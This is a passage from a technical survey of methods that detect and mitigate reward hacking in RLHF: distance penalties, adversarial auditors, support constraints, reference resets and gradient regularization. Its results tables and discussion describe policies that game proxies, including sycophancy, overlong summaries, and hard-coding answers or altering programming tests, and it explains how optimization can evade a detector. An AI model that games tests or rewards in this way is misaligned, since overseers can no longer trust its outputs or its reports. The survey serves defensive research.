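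An MOP of about 1% would therefore be expected even for the supervised model. The exact figure may be off because Miao and colleagues first remove unusual supervised responses to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution, which can make the estimated spread too small and the p-values too low. MOP is more useful for detecting changes during training than for estimating how many responses are bad.

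To check whether outliers were hacks, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify responses that were highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off-topic. Across four models and 15 datasets, these responses lay far from the supervised ones, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close. MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply when the outliers appeared. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation didn't reliably correspond to hacks. The test covers fairly blatant failures, so it provides less evidence about fluent answers that are subtly wrong.

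### The distance as a trust region

Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty, subtracting w × D(s) from each response's reward in place of a KL penalty. Their best-performing version uses w = 0.1. The table compares policies trained on InfoRM's reward with each penalty. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the response from the distance-penalty policy, followed by the percentage on which it preferred the one from the KL-penalty policy. The rest were ties.

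| Model | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0 – 13.0 | 30.0 – 24.2 | 40.6 – 18.6 | 31.5 – 27.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.4 – 16.8 | 32.0 – 26.0 | 50.2 – 11.2 | 31.7 – 24.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7 – 15.9 | 33.3 – 27.2 | 44.8 – 17.7 | 36.7 – 28.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.2 – 17.0 | 31.6 – 27.5 | 42.7 – 20.8 | 34.0 – 21.7 |

The distance penalty won every comparison, by wide margins on helpfulness and narrower ones on the two safety datasets, where hacking was more common. The safety datasets still required some penalty. On both, InfoRM without one lost to an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty for Llama 3 and Qwen, although it won for Llama 2 and Mistral.

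Because D measures departure from the supervised model's outputs, the penalty is itself a trust region, over codes instead of token probabilities. Its centre stays fixed during training, as a reference policy usually does. A policy can change its wording a great deal without being penalised if the code stays the same, which probably explains the gains on helpfulness. But the penalty could discourage the step-by-step solutions in the opening example, even though the reward model was trained on thousands of them. It would probably not discourage the invented citations, which the supervised model already produces in 30% of its answers.

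Miao and colleagues justify the penalty by showing that it resembles a worst-case estimate of the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the code. The less a number varies in the training data, the less accurately the comparisons determine its weight. The lowest reward consistent with the comparisons is then the estimated reward minus a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance, so a deviation of a given size lowers this worst-case estimate most in the directions where the training data vary least.

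The proof assumes that the compared responses came from the supervised model, but in the main experiments they came from other models. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ShareGPT conversations and trained the reward model on Anthropic's comparison data. Measuring distance from the reward model's training data, as token-support methods try to do, would match the theory better.

### A detector trained on discovered exploits

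Unfamiliar responses aren't necessarily bad, so a detector might do better by learning what reward hacks look like. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks against each other while the reward model stays frozen. The Hacker, a copy of the supervised model, searches for high-scoring exploits. The Auditor uses the reward model's last hidden layer to estimate the probability A that a response is genuinely good.

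The Hacker's reward is the proxy reward plus 0.5 log A, minus a KL penalty, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. If A is 0.21, the log term lowers the reward by 0.78. This rewards the Hacker for finding exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor then trains on those exploits.

The Auditor's examples of good responses are the preferred ones in the comparison data. Finding bad examples is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses really are good. Beigi and colleagues select the bad examples with the score S = (1 − C)G. G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's response matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred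 one in the reward model's internal representation. Suppose the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 1, 2 and 4, so G = 2. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.2, but if C is 0.1, S is 1.8 and the response looks suspicious.

The trained Auditor then stays frozen while a new policy learns from the reward r × A^m, with m = 2 or 3. At m = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. This works only if rewards are positive. Multiplying a reward of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08, so the method again depends on where the reward scale's arbitrary zero is set.

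Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three known hacks: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), writing overlong summaries, and passing programming tests by hard-coding the answers or altering the tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Test gaming | Programs correct on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
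| Supervised model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

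The audited policy kept nearly all of PPO's helpfulness, with little more sycophancy than the supervised model. Retraining the reward model on the same exploits helped less, so the Auditor's benefit didn't come only from the extra data. Test gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning. The comparison is a little unfair to InfoRM because it used the 2024 version of that method, which had no distance penalty. The audited runs also included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, so they don't show that a detector can replace the penalty.

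Hacking and detection both transferred between tasks, but not equally well. A Hacker trained only to game programming tests raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. An Auditor trained on sycophancy almost halved summary length, from 347 tokens to 178, but reduced test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. Test gaming had been 47.9% with a KL penalty alone on Llama 2, so this Auditor may have added nothing. An Auditor trained on all three hacks performed similarly to the specialised Auditors, but a new kind of hack may not resemble any of the three.

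### Penalising, stopping, relabelling and reweighting

A penalty acts on each flagged response and lets training continue. Stopping the run is simpler but gives up any further improvement. On two datasets with Llama 2, Miao and colleagues found that stopping an ordinary PPO run when MOP rose gave better results than a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues, however, found that a penalty and early stopping lead to the same gold reward at a given KL. The results may differ because MOP gave a better stopping point than the KL weight did.

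Of these remedies, only asking people to label flagged responses adds information about what people want. A detector reduces the number of labels needed. In the three-response example, the reference policy produces the overrated response C once in a thousand samples. If a detector flags C and 1% of everything else, about one in 11 flagged responses is C. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary label, whereas under a penalty it discourages the policy from producing a good response.

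When new labels are too expensive, developers can reweight the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with each comparison weighted by how much more likely its two responses have become:

weight = [π(y⁺) π(y⁻)] / [π₀(y⁺) π₀(y⁻)]

In the three-response example at β = 1, the comparison of A with C gets a weight of 54, and the comparison of A with B gets a weight of about 1. This weighting fits the reward model mainly to responses that the policy now produces, at the expense of those it no longer produces. Ackermann and colleagues then re-centre the KL penalty on the current policy, where the new reward model should be more accurate, and resume training.

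Reweighting can't help if the data contain no comparison with C. It also makes the result depend on very few labels. In Ackermann and colleagues' error bound, the error is proportional to the largest weight, so a largest weight of 54 would require roughly 2,900 times as much data for the same guarantee. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001 for language models, which turns 54 into 1.004. Even a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely would get a weight of about 1.1.

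With a 1-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, the method raised the win rate against the dataset's own summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. Much of this gain may come from re-centring the penalty. In a separate comparison with one run per setting, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, while re-centring the penalty but keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% when the reward model was retrained once and 71.7% when it was retrained twice. Because the weights were so close to equal, it isn't clear how much the correction itself contributed.

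### False alarms and evasion

For high-scoring responses in the sycophancy task, the Auditor wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine answers and missed 8.6% of exploits. At these error rates, if 1% of a policy's responses were exploits, only 12% of the flagged responses would be exploits, so most flags early in a run, when exploits are rare, would be false. If 26% were exploits, the share that Beigi and colleagues report late in training, 83% of the flagged responses would be exploits.

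The error rates may also be optimistic. Beigi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.82 for the same task, meaning that the Auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit 82% of the time. The error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the responses used to measure them, so the 0.82 must come from a different set of responses, on which the Auditor did worse.

Good responses of a new kind are especially at risk of being flagged by mistake. InfoRM defines normal responses by those of the supervised model, and the Auditor's examples of good answers come from the original comparisons. Neither set contains the excellent response that the reference model writes twice in a billion samples. A detector may flag that response for the same reason it flags a novel hack, and a penalty would undo the exploration that found it. Beigi and colleagues found that a moderate value of m improved both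 honesty and usefulness, but higher values began to suppress genuine answers.

Once a detector's output affects the reward, optimization can also exploit the detector's errors. The product r × A^m is another proxy, and its highest-scoring responses may be exploits that the Auditor missed. Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing the Auditor is safe because it has faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and ordinary training applies less pressure. Their results support this for the runs they tried, but a longer run or a more capable policy could find exploits that the Hacker never did. Beigi and colleagues themselves make this criticism of retrained reward models, calling them a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around.

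Training against a detector also makes it a less reliable measure of hacking. The distance penalty directly reduces the distance from which MOP is calculated, so MOP would fall even if the policy had found hacks with ordinary-looking codes. Miao and colleagues cite the low MOP of policies trained with the penalty as evidence that it prevents hacking, but GPT-4's separate judgements are better evidence.

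Developers can keep a second detector out of training and use it only to monitor the policy. A language model that reads the responses could do this without access to the reward model. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines data on reward hacking from 11 public datasets into a benchmark. Off-the-shelf language models achieved AUCs from 0.817 to 0.962 on its main, open-ended task. The four best models were less accurate on two datasets of agents that use tools over many steps. Fine-tuning a detector on one type of task improved its average accuracy on that type but not on the others.

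## Restricting the policy to what the reward model has seen

A developer can model the reward model's training data and penalise the policy for departing from it, instead of measuring distance from a starting model or learning to recognise particular exploits. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO) in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They argue that a KL limit keeps the policy near the starting model, but the reward model is reliable near its training data, and these two regions may overlap only partly. A loose KL limit therefore lets the policy leave the reliable region in some directions, while a tight one keeps it from good responses that the reward model could have scored.

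The mismatch is largest when the comparisons came from other models. In Dai and colleagues' main experiments, the policy starts as Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, while the comparisons come from UltraFeedback, which includes responses from much stronger models such as GPT-4. In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues also try to keep the policy near the source of its data, but they measure closeness to the model that generated the samples, whereas BSPO needs only the responses.

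### A second output on the reward model

In BSPO, the behaviour policy is the next-token distribution of the reward model's training data. Let π_D(a|s) be the probability that token a comes next in those data, given the prompt and text so far, s. Dai and colleagues keep the language model's own output layer alongside the one that produces the score, and train the network to minimise

preference loss − 0.01 × average log π_D(token | text so far).

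The extra task hardly affected accuracy on held-out comparisons. In the theory, a token is supported if π_D(a|s) is above zero, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

To check whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy, Dai and colleagues collected responses throughout PPO training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. That run had the widest gap, and two repeats gave 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%. Support clearly helps predict accuracy, but the reward model still got about a quarter of the supported pairs wrong.

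Length and timing may explain part of the gap. A long response is more likely to include an unsupported token, and unsupported responses become more common late in training, when the policy has had longer to exploit the proxy. Comparing equally long responses from the same stage of training would show how much the tokens themselves contribute to the gap.

### The minimum value for unsupported tokens

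Like batch-constrained Q-learning, BSPO restricts the policy to actions found in a fixed dataset, in this case the reward model's training data. However, the policy still generates new responses during training.

BSPO changes how training estimates Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward after writing token a. The usual procedure, called the Bellman operator, repeatedly replaces each estimate with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy will write next. BSPO does this only for supported tokens:

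- If π_D(a|s) > 0, the new Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's next tokens a′.
- If π_D(a|s) = 0, the new Q(s, a) = Q_min, the lowest total reward possible.

Suppose responses have two tokens. The first is M or N, and the second is 1 or 2. The data include M1, M2 and N1, but not N2. The proxy gives these three responses rewards of 1, 0 and 2, respectively, and extrapolates to a reward of 6 for N2. Q_min is −5, there is no discounting, and the policy is initially equally likely to pick either option for each token.

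Ordinary evaluation gives M a value of 0.5 and N a value of 4, so training moves towards N2. Under BSPO, writing 2 after N is worth −5. This lowers the value of N to −1.5, even though N is a supported token, because the policy still follows it with 2 half the time. If the policy then switches to the highest-valued token at every position, it starts with M and writes 1 after either first token. At the next evaluation, M is worth 1 and N is worth 2, the same as under ordinary evaluation, so the policy switches to N1, the best response in the data.

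Dai and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The modified operator converges to the same values from any starting estimates. A policy that picks the highest-valued token everywhere then uses only supported tokens, and for such a policy those tokens keep their ordinary values. From then on, each update improves the expected reward until the policy is the best one the data support. The first update can lower the proxy reward. In the example, it falls from 2.25 to 1 because the policy no longer picks the overrated N2.

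As in TRPO's theorem, the reward here is the proxy reward, so BSPO would converge to N1 even if N1's true reward were −3. The theorem shows that the policy stays within the supported region, but not that the reward model is accurate in that region. It also assumes exact values at every position, including positions in text beginning with N after the policy has stopped writing N. A real run has to estimate values from the responses it samples.

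The practical version of BSPO uses PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward from the text so far. BSPO sets the critic's target to −15 whenever the latest token is unsupported. Values from −10 to −25 gave similar results when the lowest reward was −10. An ensemble penalty lowers the score of the whole response, whereas BSPO leaves that score unchanged and penalises the unsupported token.

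### Gold reward at larger KL distances

Dai and colleagues trained a gold model from Llama3-8B on 57,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. They used it to relabel 30,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on the relabelled data. With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training and ended higher than that of any other method.

Most of the alternatives raised the proxy reward while the gold reward eventually fell. Ensembles of four reward models only delayed the decline, perhaps because the models shared errors, as Dai and colleagues suggest. Another baseline, constrained PPO, kept the proxy reward near the level at which the gold reward had peaked in earlier runs, but the gold reward continued to change. The same proxy score can therefore correspond to different levels of quality.

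The comparison with KL penalties is the most relevant evidence for basing the boundary on the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty weights and plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the initial model. BSPO's gold reward was still rising at distances where gold reward in the KL-penalised runs had already declined. In ordinary runs, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as overoptimization set in, while under BSPO it stayed low. Responses from PPO and from the ensemble with a variance penalty drifted towards the maximum length, the KL penalty kept responses short, and BSPO's were in between.

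Dai and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the original UltraFeedback preferences and used GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy to the initial model.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

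At 158 steps, BSPO beat PPO 63.1% of the time and the ensemble 56.8%. This test did not include PPO with a KL penalty, so the claim that a data boundary works better than a KL limit rests on the gold-model experiments. In a separate comparison, BSPO beat DPO 73.7% of the time and DPO with an added supervised loss 70.3%. BSPO also kept improving when Dai and colleagues reversed or corrupted 15% of the proxy's labels, although every method ended with a lower gold reward.

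These experiments relied on GPT-4o and a gold model, which is more consistent than people are, so none of them shows how BSPO performs when human annotators make systematic mistakes. If labelers had preferred copied sentences, as they did with the GPT-2 summaries, copying would be well supported by the data and BSPO would not discourage it.

### What the threshold lets through

A softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, so every token would count as supported. Dai and colleagues therefore treat a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is 0.0001 or less. Thresholds of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001 all worked, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed the improvement in gold reward. The usable range is wide, but developers still need a way to find it, and these experiments used a gold model to judge the results.

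The three-response example shows how much can depend on this threshold. Suppose each response is a single token and the reward model's data follow the reference probabilities. Response C, which the proxy badly overrates, has a probability of 0.001, so it counts as supported at the usual threshold. BSPO therefore does not penalize it, and the best supported policy always answers C, giving a true reward of −3, compared with 0.38 under the best KL penalty. With a threshold of 0.002, C would be unsupported and the policy would always answer B, giving a true reward of 1, which no KL penalty in the example could match.

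Dai and colleagues' pseudo-code keeps a reference penalty, which would limit the damage in the first case. Because the penalty is still present, their results don't establish that a data boundary can replace it entirely.

A token-by-token test can also miss a response that is unfamiliar as a whole. If each of 100 tokens has a 1% probability in its context, every token is far above the threshold, but the data distribution would produce the full response with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. The reward model scores the full response, so its score is an extrapolation even though every token passes BSPO's test. The test also misses changes in how often a feature appears. The policies that learned to put lists in half their answers, when only 8% of the training responses had them, used ordinary tokens to do so.

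The coverage coefficient of Huang and colleagues gives a sense of how weak this guarantee is, since the bound on the reward model's error grows with the square root of the coefficient. If a policy always writes a token whose probability in the data is just above 0.0001, the coefficient is almost 10,000, so the error could be nearly 100 times as large as on the training data. With two such tokens in a row, the error could be nearly 10,000 times as large. Actual errors may be far smaller, but support alone doesn't rule out errors this large.

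The test can also produce false alarms, since fewer than 10,000 tokens can be supported at any position. Suppose the tokens below the threshold together have a 0.1% chance of being sampled at each position. Then 26% of 300-token responses would contain at least one unsupported token, even if they came from the data's own distribution. Dai and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes rare tokens more likely and probably increased the number of unsupported tokens in their runs.

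Dai and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty with unfamiliar prompts. If the comparisons contain no medical questions, for instance, the reward model may be unable to judge any answer to a medical question reliably. The network will still give ordinary English words high probabilities after such a question, so a fluent answer may pass the test.

### Exploration inside and outside the data

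Miao and colleagues note that a KL penalty limits how much a policy can explore. BSPO removes that limit for responses the data support. If the comparisons include enough step-by-step solutions, BSPO does not penalize a policy for starting to write them in most of its answers, even if the reference rarely does. The policy still has to sample such a solution first, and BSPO, unlike XPO, does not encourage it to try rare responses.

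Outside the data, BSPO is stricter than a KL penalty. A large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty, but in BSPO's theory no reward can make an unsupported token worthwhile. How BSPO treats a rare, excellent response therefore depends on what makes it rare, as was also true of Vassoyan and colleagues' weighted penalty. The whole response is supported if it is rare because many of its tokens are moderately unlikely, but if one very unlikely token makes it rare, BSPO blocks it however good it is.

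New comparisons could show whether the unlikely token deserves a high score. Retraining on them would update both the reward and the boundary, so developers could widen the supported region by choosing which unfamiliar responses to label.

### A mixed replication

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found no public code for BSPO and wrote their own version. They compared it with KL-penalized Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and with their own method, SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO reduces or reverses a response's influence if a small change to the reward model's final layer could move the response's score across the average for that prompt. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses, as judged by a gold model.

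| Task and policy | Supervised model | Dr.GRPO with KL penalty | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

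BSPO clearly beat the KL-penalised baseline with the two smaller summarisation models but clearly lost to it with the two larger ones. On AlpacaFarm it did slightly better than the baseline but worse than the supervised model, whereas Dai and colleagues had reported steady improvement on that dataset with a different policy and proxy. The BSPO figures in the last four rows come from single runs. Ono and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, reimplemented BSPO and may not have shown it at its best, although they did try three thresholds within the range that had worked before.

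The source of the comparisons probably explains some of the difference. Ono and colleagues trained their reward models on pairs of responses from the supervised model, which was also the reference policy. A KL limit was therefore already centred on the reward model's data, so BSPO had less mismatch to correct than in the UltraFeedback experiments.

BSPO's steps also took 25% to 32% longer than Dr.GRPO's. Dai and colleagues had called BSPO's overhead negligible compared with PPO, which already needs a critic. SignCert-PO took about as long as Dr.GRPO and doesn't need the reward model's training data, but it still depended on the reference penalty. When Ono and colleagues lowered the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.001 on Pythia 1B, gold reward collapsed with both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO.

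## Moving the reference and seeking flatter optima

A reference penalty hinders training more as training goes on, because every change from the starting model, good or bad, adds to the divergence. Several groups therefore move the reference. In a reference reset, the current policy becomes the new reference after a certain number of steps, which returns the penalty to zero. Resets limit how far the policy can drift between resets, but not how far it can drift in total.

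The reset interval connects the two kinds of KL limit. Without resets, the penalty is an ordinary reference penalty, but if the reference is reset before every batch, it is the policy that generated the rollouts, and the penalty limits each step. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the second option to train agents, penalising divergence only from the version of the model that collected the data.

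### Trust Region DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied the idea to DPO and called the result Trust Region DPO. Their hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Their soft update moves the reference a fraction α of the way towards the policy at every step:

new reference parameters = α × policy parameters + (1 − α) × old reference parameters

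Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to keep DPO from getting stuck. Let m be the quantity inside the σ of DPO's loss, which measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response than the reference does. Each pair's gradient has a weight of σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start, when m is zero, and falls to 0.05 when m reaches 3. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which shifts probability to responses that nobody compared. They suspect that training can no longer reverse this once the weights are small. Copying the policy into the reference returns m to zero and the weight to 0.5.

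With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, the hard update raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%, and the soft update raised it to 27.3%. The gains were smaller for Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, from 40.3% to 42.8% with the hard update and 43.5% with the soft one. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied. In their own dialogue experiments, moving and fixed references gave similar quality at small divergences from the starting model, but the moving reference did better at larger ones.

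It is unclear how fast the reference should move. On TL;DR summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a hard update every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO 47% to 42%, but lost 30% to 60% with an update every 64 steps. This suggests that slow updates are better, but a soft update with α = 0.6 also won, 47% to 41%, even though it keeps the reference only a step or two behind the policy. With α = 0.8, the model lost 19% to 75%, but the Llama 3 models did well with α = 0.8 and with hard updates every 32 steps.

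### Resets in long reasoning runs

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used resets to keep a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improving over eight consecutive training runs with verifiable rewards. Although the KL penalty's weight was only 0.0001, they observed that the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the updates. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied the policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's stored state.

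The first reset gives the clearest evidence. When the first run was extended without a reset, its score on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with the same training settings, validation scores continued to rise. This comparison doesn't show whether the new reference or the cleared optimiser was responsible, and several later resets coincided with new data, a changed reward or more responses per prompt. The final model's average gains were 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, although the original model had lost many points on the puzzles by formatting its answers wrongly.

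Other reasoning recipes move the reference on a schedule. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run with a 32-billion-parameter model that replaced the reference every 400 steps. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use a moving average of the policy's parameters as the reference, much like the soft update. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% to 53.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter search agent's average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%.

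When answers can be checked, it is fairly safe to stop penalizing earlier drift by resetting the reference policy, because the checker works as well on unusual responses as on familiar ones, apart from any loopholes. A learned reward model is less reliable on unusual responses, and resets remove the limit that was supposed to keep the policy near the reward model's training data.

### Why resets should add nothing

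The formula for the optimal policy suggests that resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty. If the first round of training reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). The second round starts from this policy as its reference and multiplies by exp(r(y)/β) again. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/(β/k)),

which is exactly the optimum of a single run with weight β/k.

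In the three-response example, four rounds at β = 2 therefore produce the β = 0.5 policy, which gives the overrated response C 88% of the time.

A developer who wants that policy could lower β and skip the resets. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues derive this equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but show that it fails to predict what happens in practice. They trained summarisers on TL;DR with a version of GRPO, resetting the reference every 200 steps. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the training comparisons and to judge the final summaries against those in the dataset.

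| Model | Supervised only | DPO | Trust Region DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made no difference for the fourth. That model had by far the best result with a fixed reference, so it may have had less overoptimization to prevent. Trust Region DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO, which casts some doubt on the large gains that Gorbatovski and colleagues reported. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that resets help only when there is a reward model whose errors the policy can exploit.

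Even with a weaker penalty, no fixed β matched the resets at any distance from the initial model. In one comparison, five rounds with resets at β = 0.3 should have matched a single run at β = 0.06. Both reached similar proxy rewards after about 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to β/2, β/3 and so on in successive rounds. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

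The derivation assumes that every round reaches its exact optimum, and it does not cover the intermediate policies. Many policies can earn the same proxy reward, so two methods can have equal proxy reward but differ in true reward. The experiments do not establish why resets lead to policies with higher true reward at the same proxy reward.

### Sharp peaks as likely errors

Ackermann and colleagues think resets lead training to flatter optima, where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly change the expected proxy reward, whereas at a sharp optimum they lower it a lot. They argue that sharp peaks in a proxy reward are usually mistakes. Two answers that mean nearly the same thing should be about equally good, so if adding a few brackets to an answer raises its score from 1 to 5, the reward model is probably wrong about at least one version. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for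 Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for image generators, which can find tiny changes to an image that raise its score without improving it.

The theorem has three steps. First, if the policy is at a flat maximum, the proxy reward can't be very steep around the policy's typical responses. Second, the policy will then rarely produce two responses that are close together but have very different proxy rewards. Third, each such pair is evidence of an error if the true reward changes smoothly. Suppose the true reward can change by at most L per unit of distance, and let P be the probability that two sampled responses lie within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward. If K is greater than Lδ, then

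excess loss ≥ 2 [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² P,

where the excess loss is how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would. With Lδ = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 10%, it is at least 0.022.

The assumptions don't fit language models well. The proof treats a response as a point in continuous space, drawn from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and it requires both the proxy and the true reward to be smooth. Text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but they acknowledge that this may fail in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The inequality also gives only a lower bound on the reward model's error, so a flatter optimum reduces the error that the theorem can prove, but the model may still have other errors.

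Their measurements support the idea more directly. They tracked the gradient norm, the steepness of the expected proxy reward with respect to the policy's parameters. After each reset of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the norm gradually fell. The policy's sharpness fell with it, and the reward model became better at predicting the gold model's preferences between the policy's own responses, so the next round began with a more accurate reward model. On this account, resets work only if training continues well after the reward has stopped rising, and longer rounds did give better gold reward at the same KL. Most experiments used rounds of 200 steps because rounds of 400 took too much compute.

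These quantities all changed together within a round, so the measurements can't show that flatness caused the better accuracy. A stronger test is to reduce the gradient norm directly.

### Penalising the gradient

Gradient regularization replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared gradient norm. If J is the expected proxy reward, training maximises

J − γ ‖∇J‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the proxy has two peaks of height 1. One rises over a distance of 0.1 in parameter space and the other over a distance of 1, so their average slopes are 10 and 1. With γ = 0.01, the penalty on the way up is about 1 for the narrow peak and 0.01 for the broad one. Climbing the narrow peak costs about as much as it gains. The penalty vanishes at the top of both peaks, where the gradient is zero, so it works by making narrow peaks hard to climb.

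Computing the exact gradient of this penalty would take a lot of computation, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate it. They compute the ordinary gradient for a batch, move the parameters very slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, and compute the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how sharply the reward surface curves. They then restore the parameters and add a multiple of this difference to the original gradient. In one experiment, the second gradient lengthened the policy update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

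They compared this with KL penalties on the AlpacaFarm instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons used to train the reward models and judged the final responses. Assuming its judgments are correct, the test therefore measures how well each method avoids the reward models' errors. The table shows win rates against the dataset's reference responses.

| Training method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
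|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, while resets did no better than a fixed reference overall. The differences at the two smaller sizes are modest compared with the variation between runs. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with two other supervised models and reward models, the win rate with a KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%. Gradient regularization averaged 32.6% over the three versions, against 30.4% for the KL penalty and 30.6% for resets. Gradient regularization helped most with the weaker reward models, and resets did best with the most accurate one.

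Gradient regularization also seems sensitive to its implementation. In single runs with Pythia 1B on TL;DR, the best setting scored 58.4%. This is lower than the earlier results for a fixed KL penalty and for resets, though the runs may not be directly comparable. At the same γ, the score fell to about 49% when the second gradient used freshly sampled responses, which is the more correct procedure, or when the small shift included the model's input and output layers.

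### When a KL limit is worth its cost

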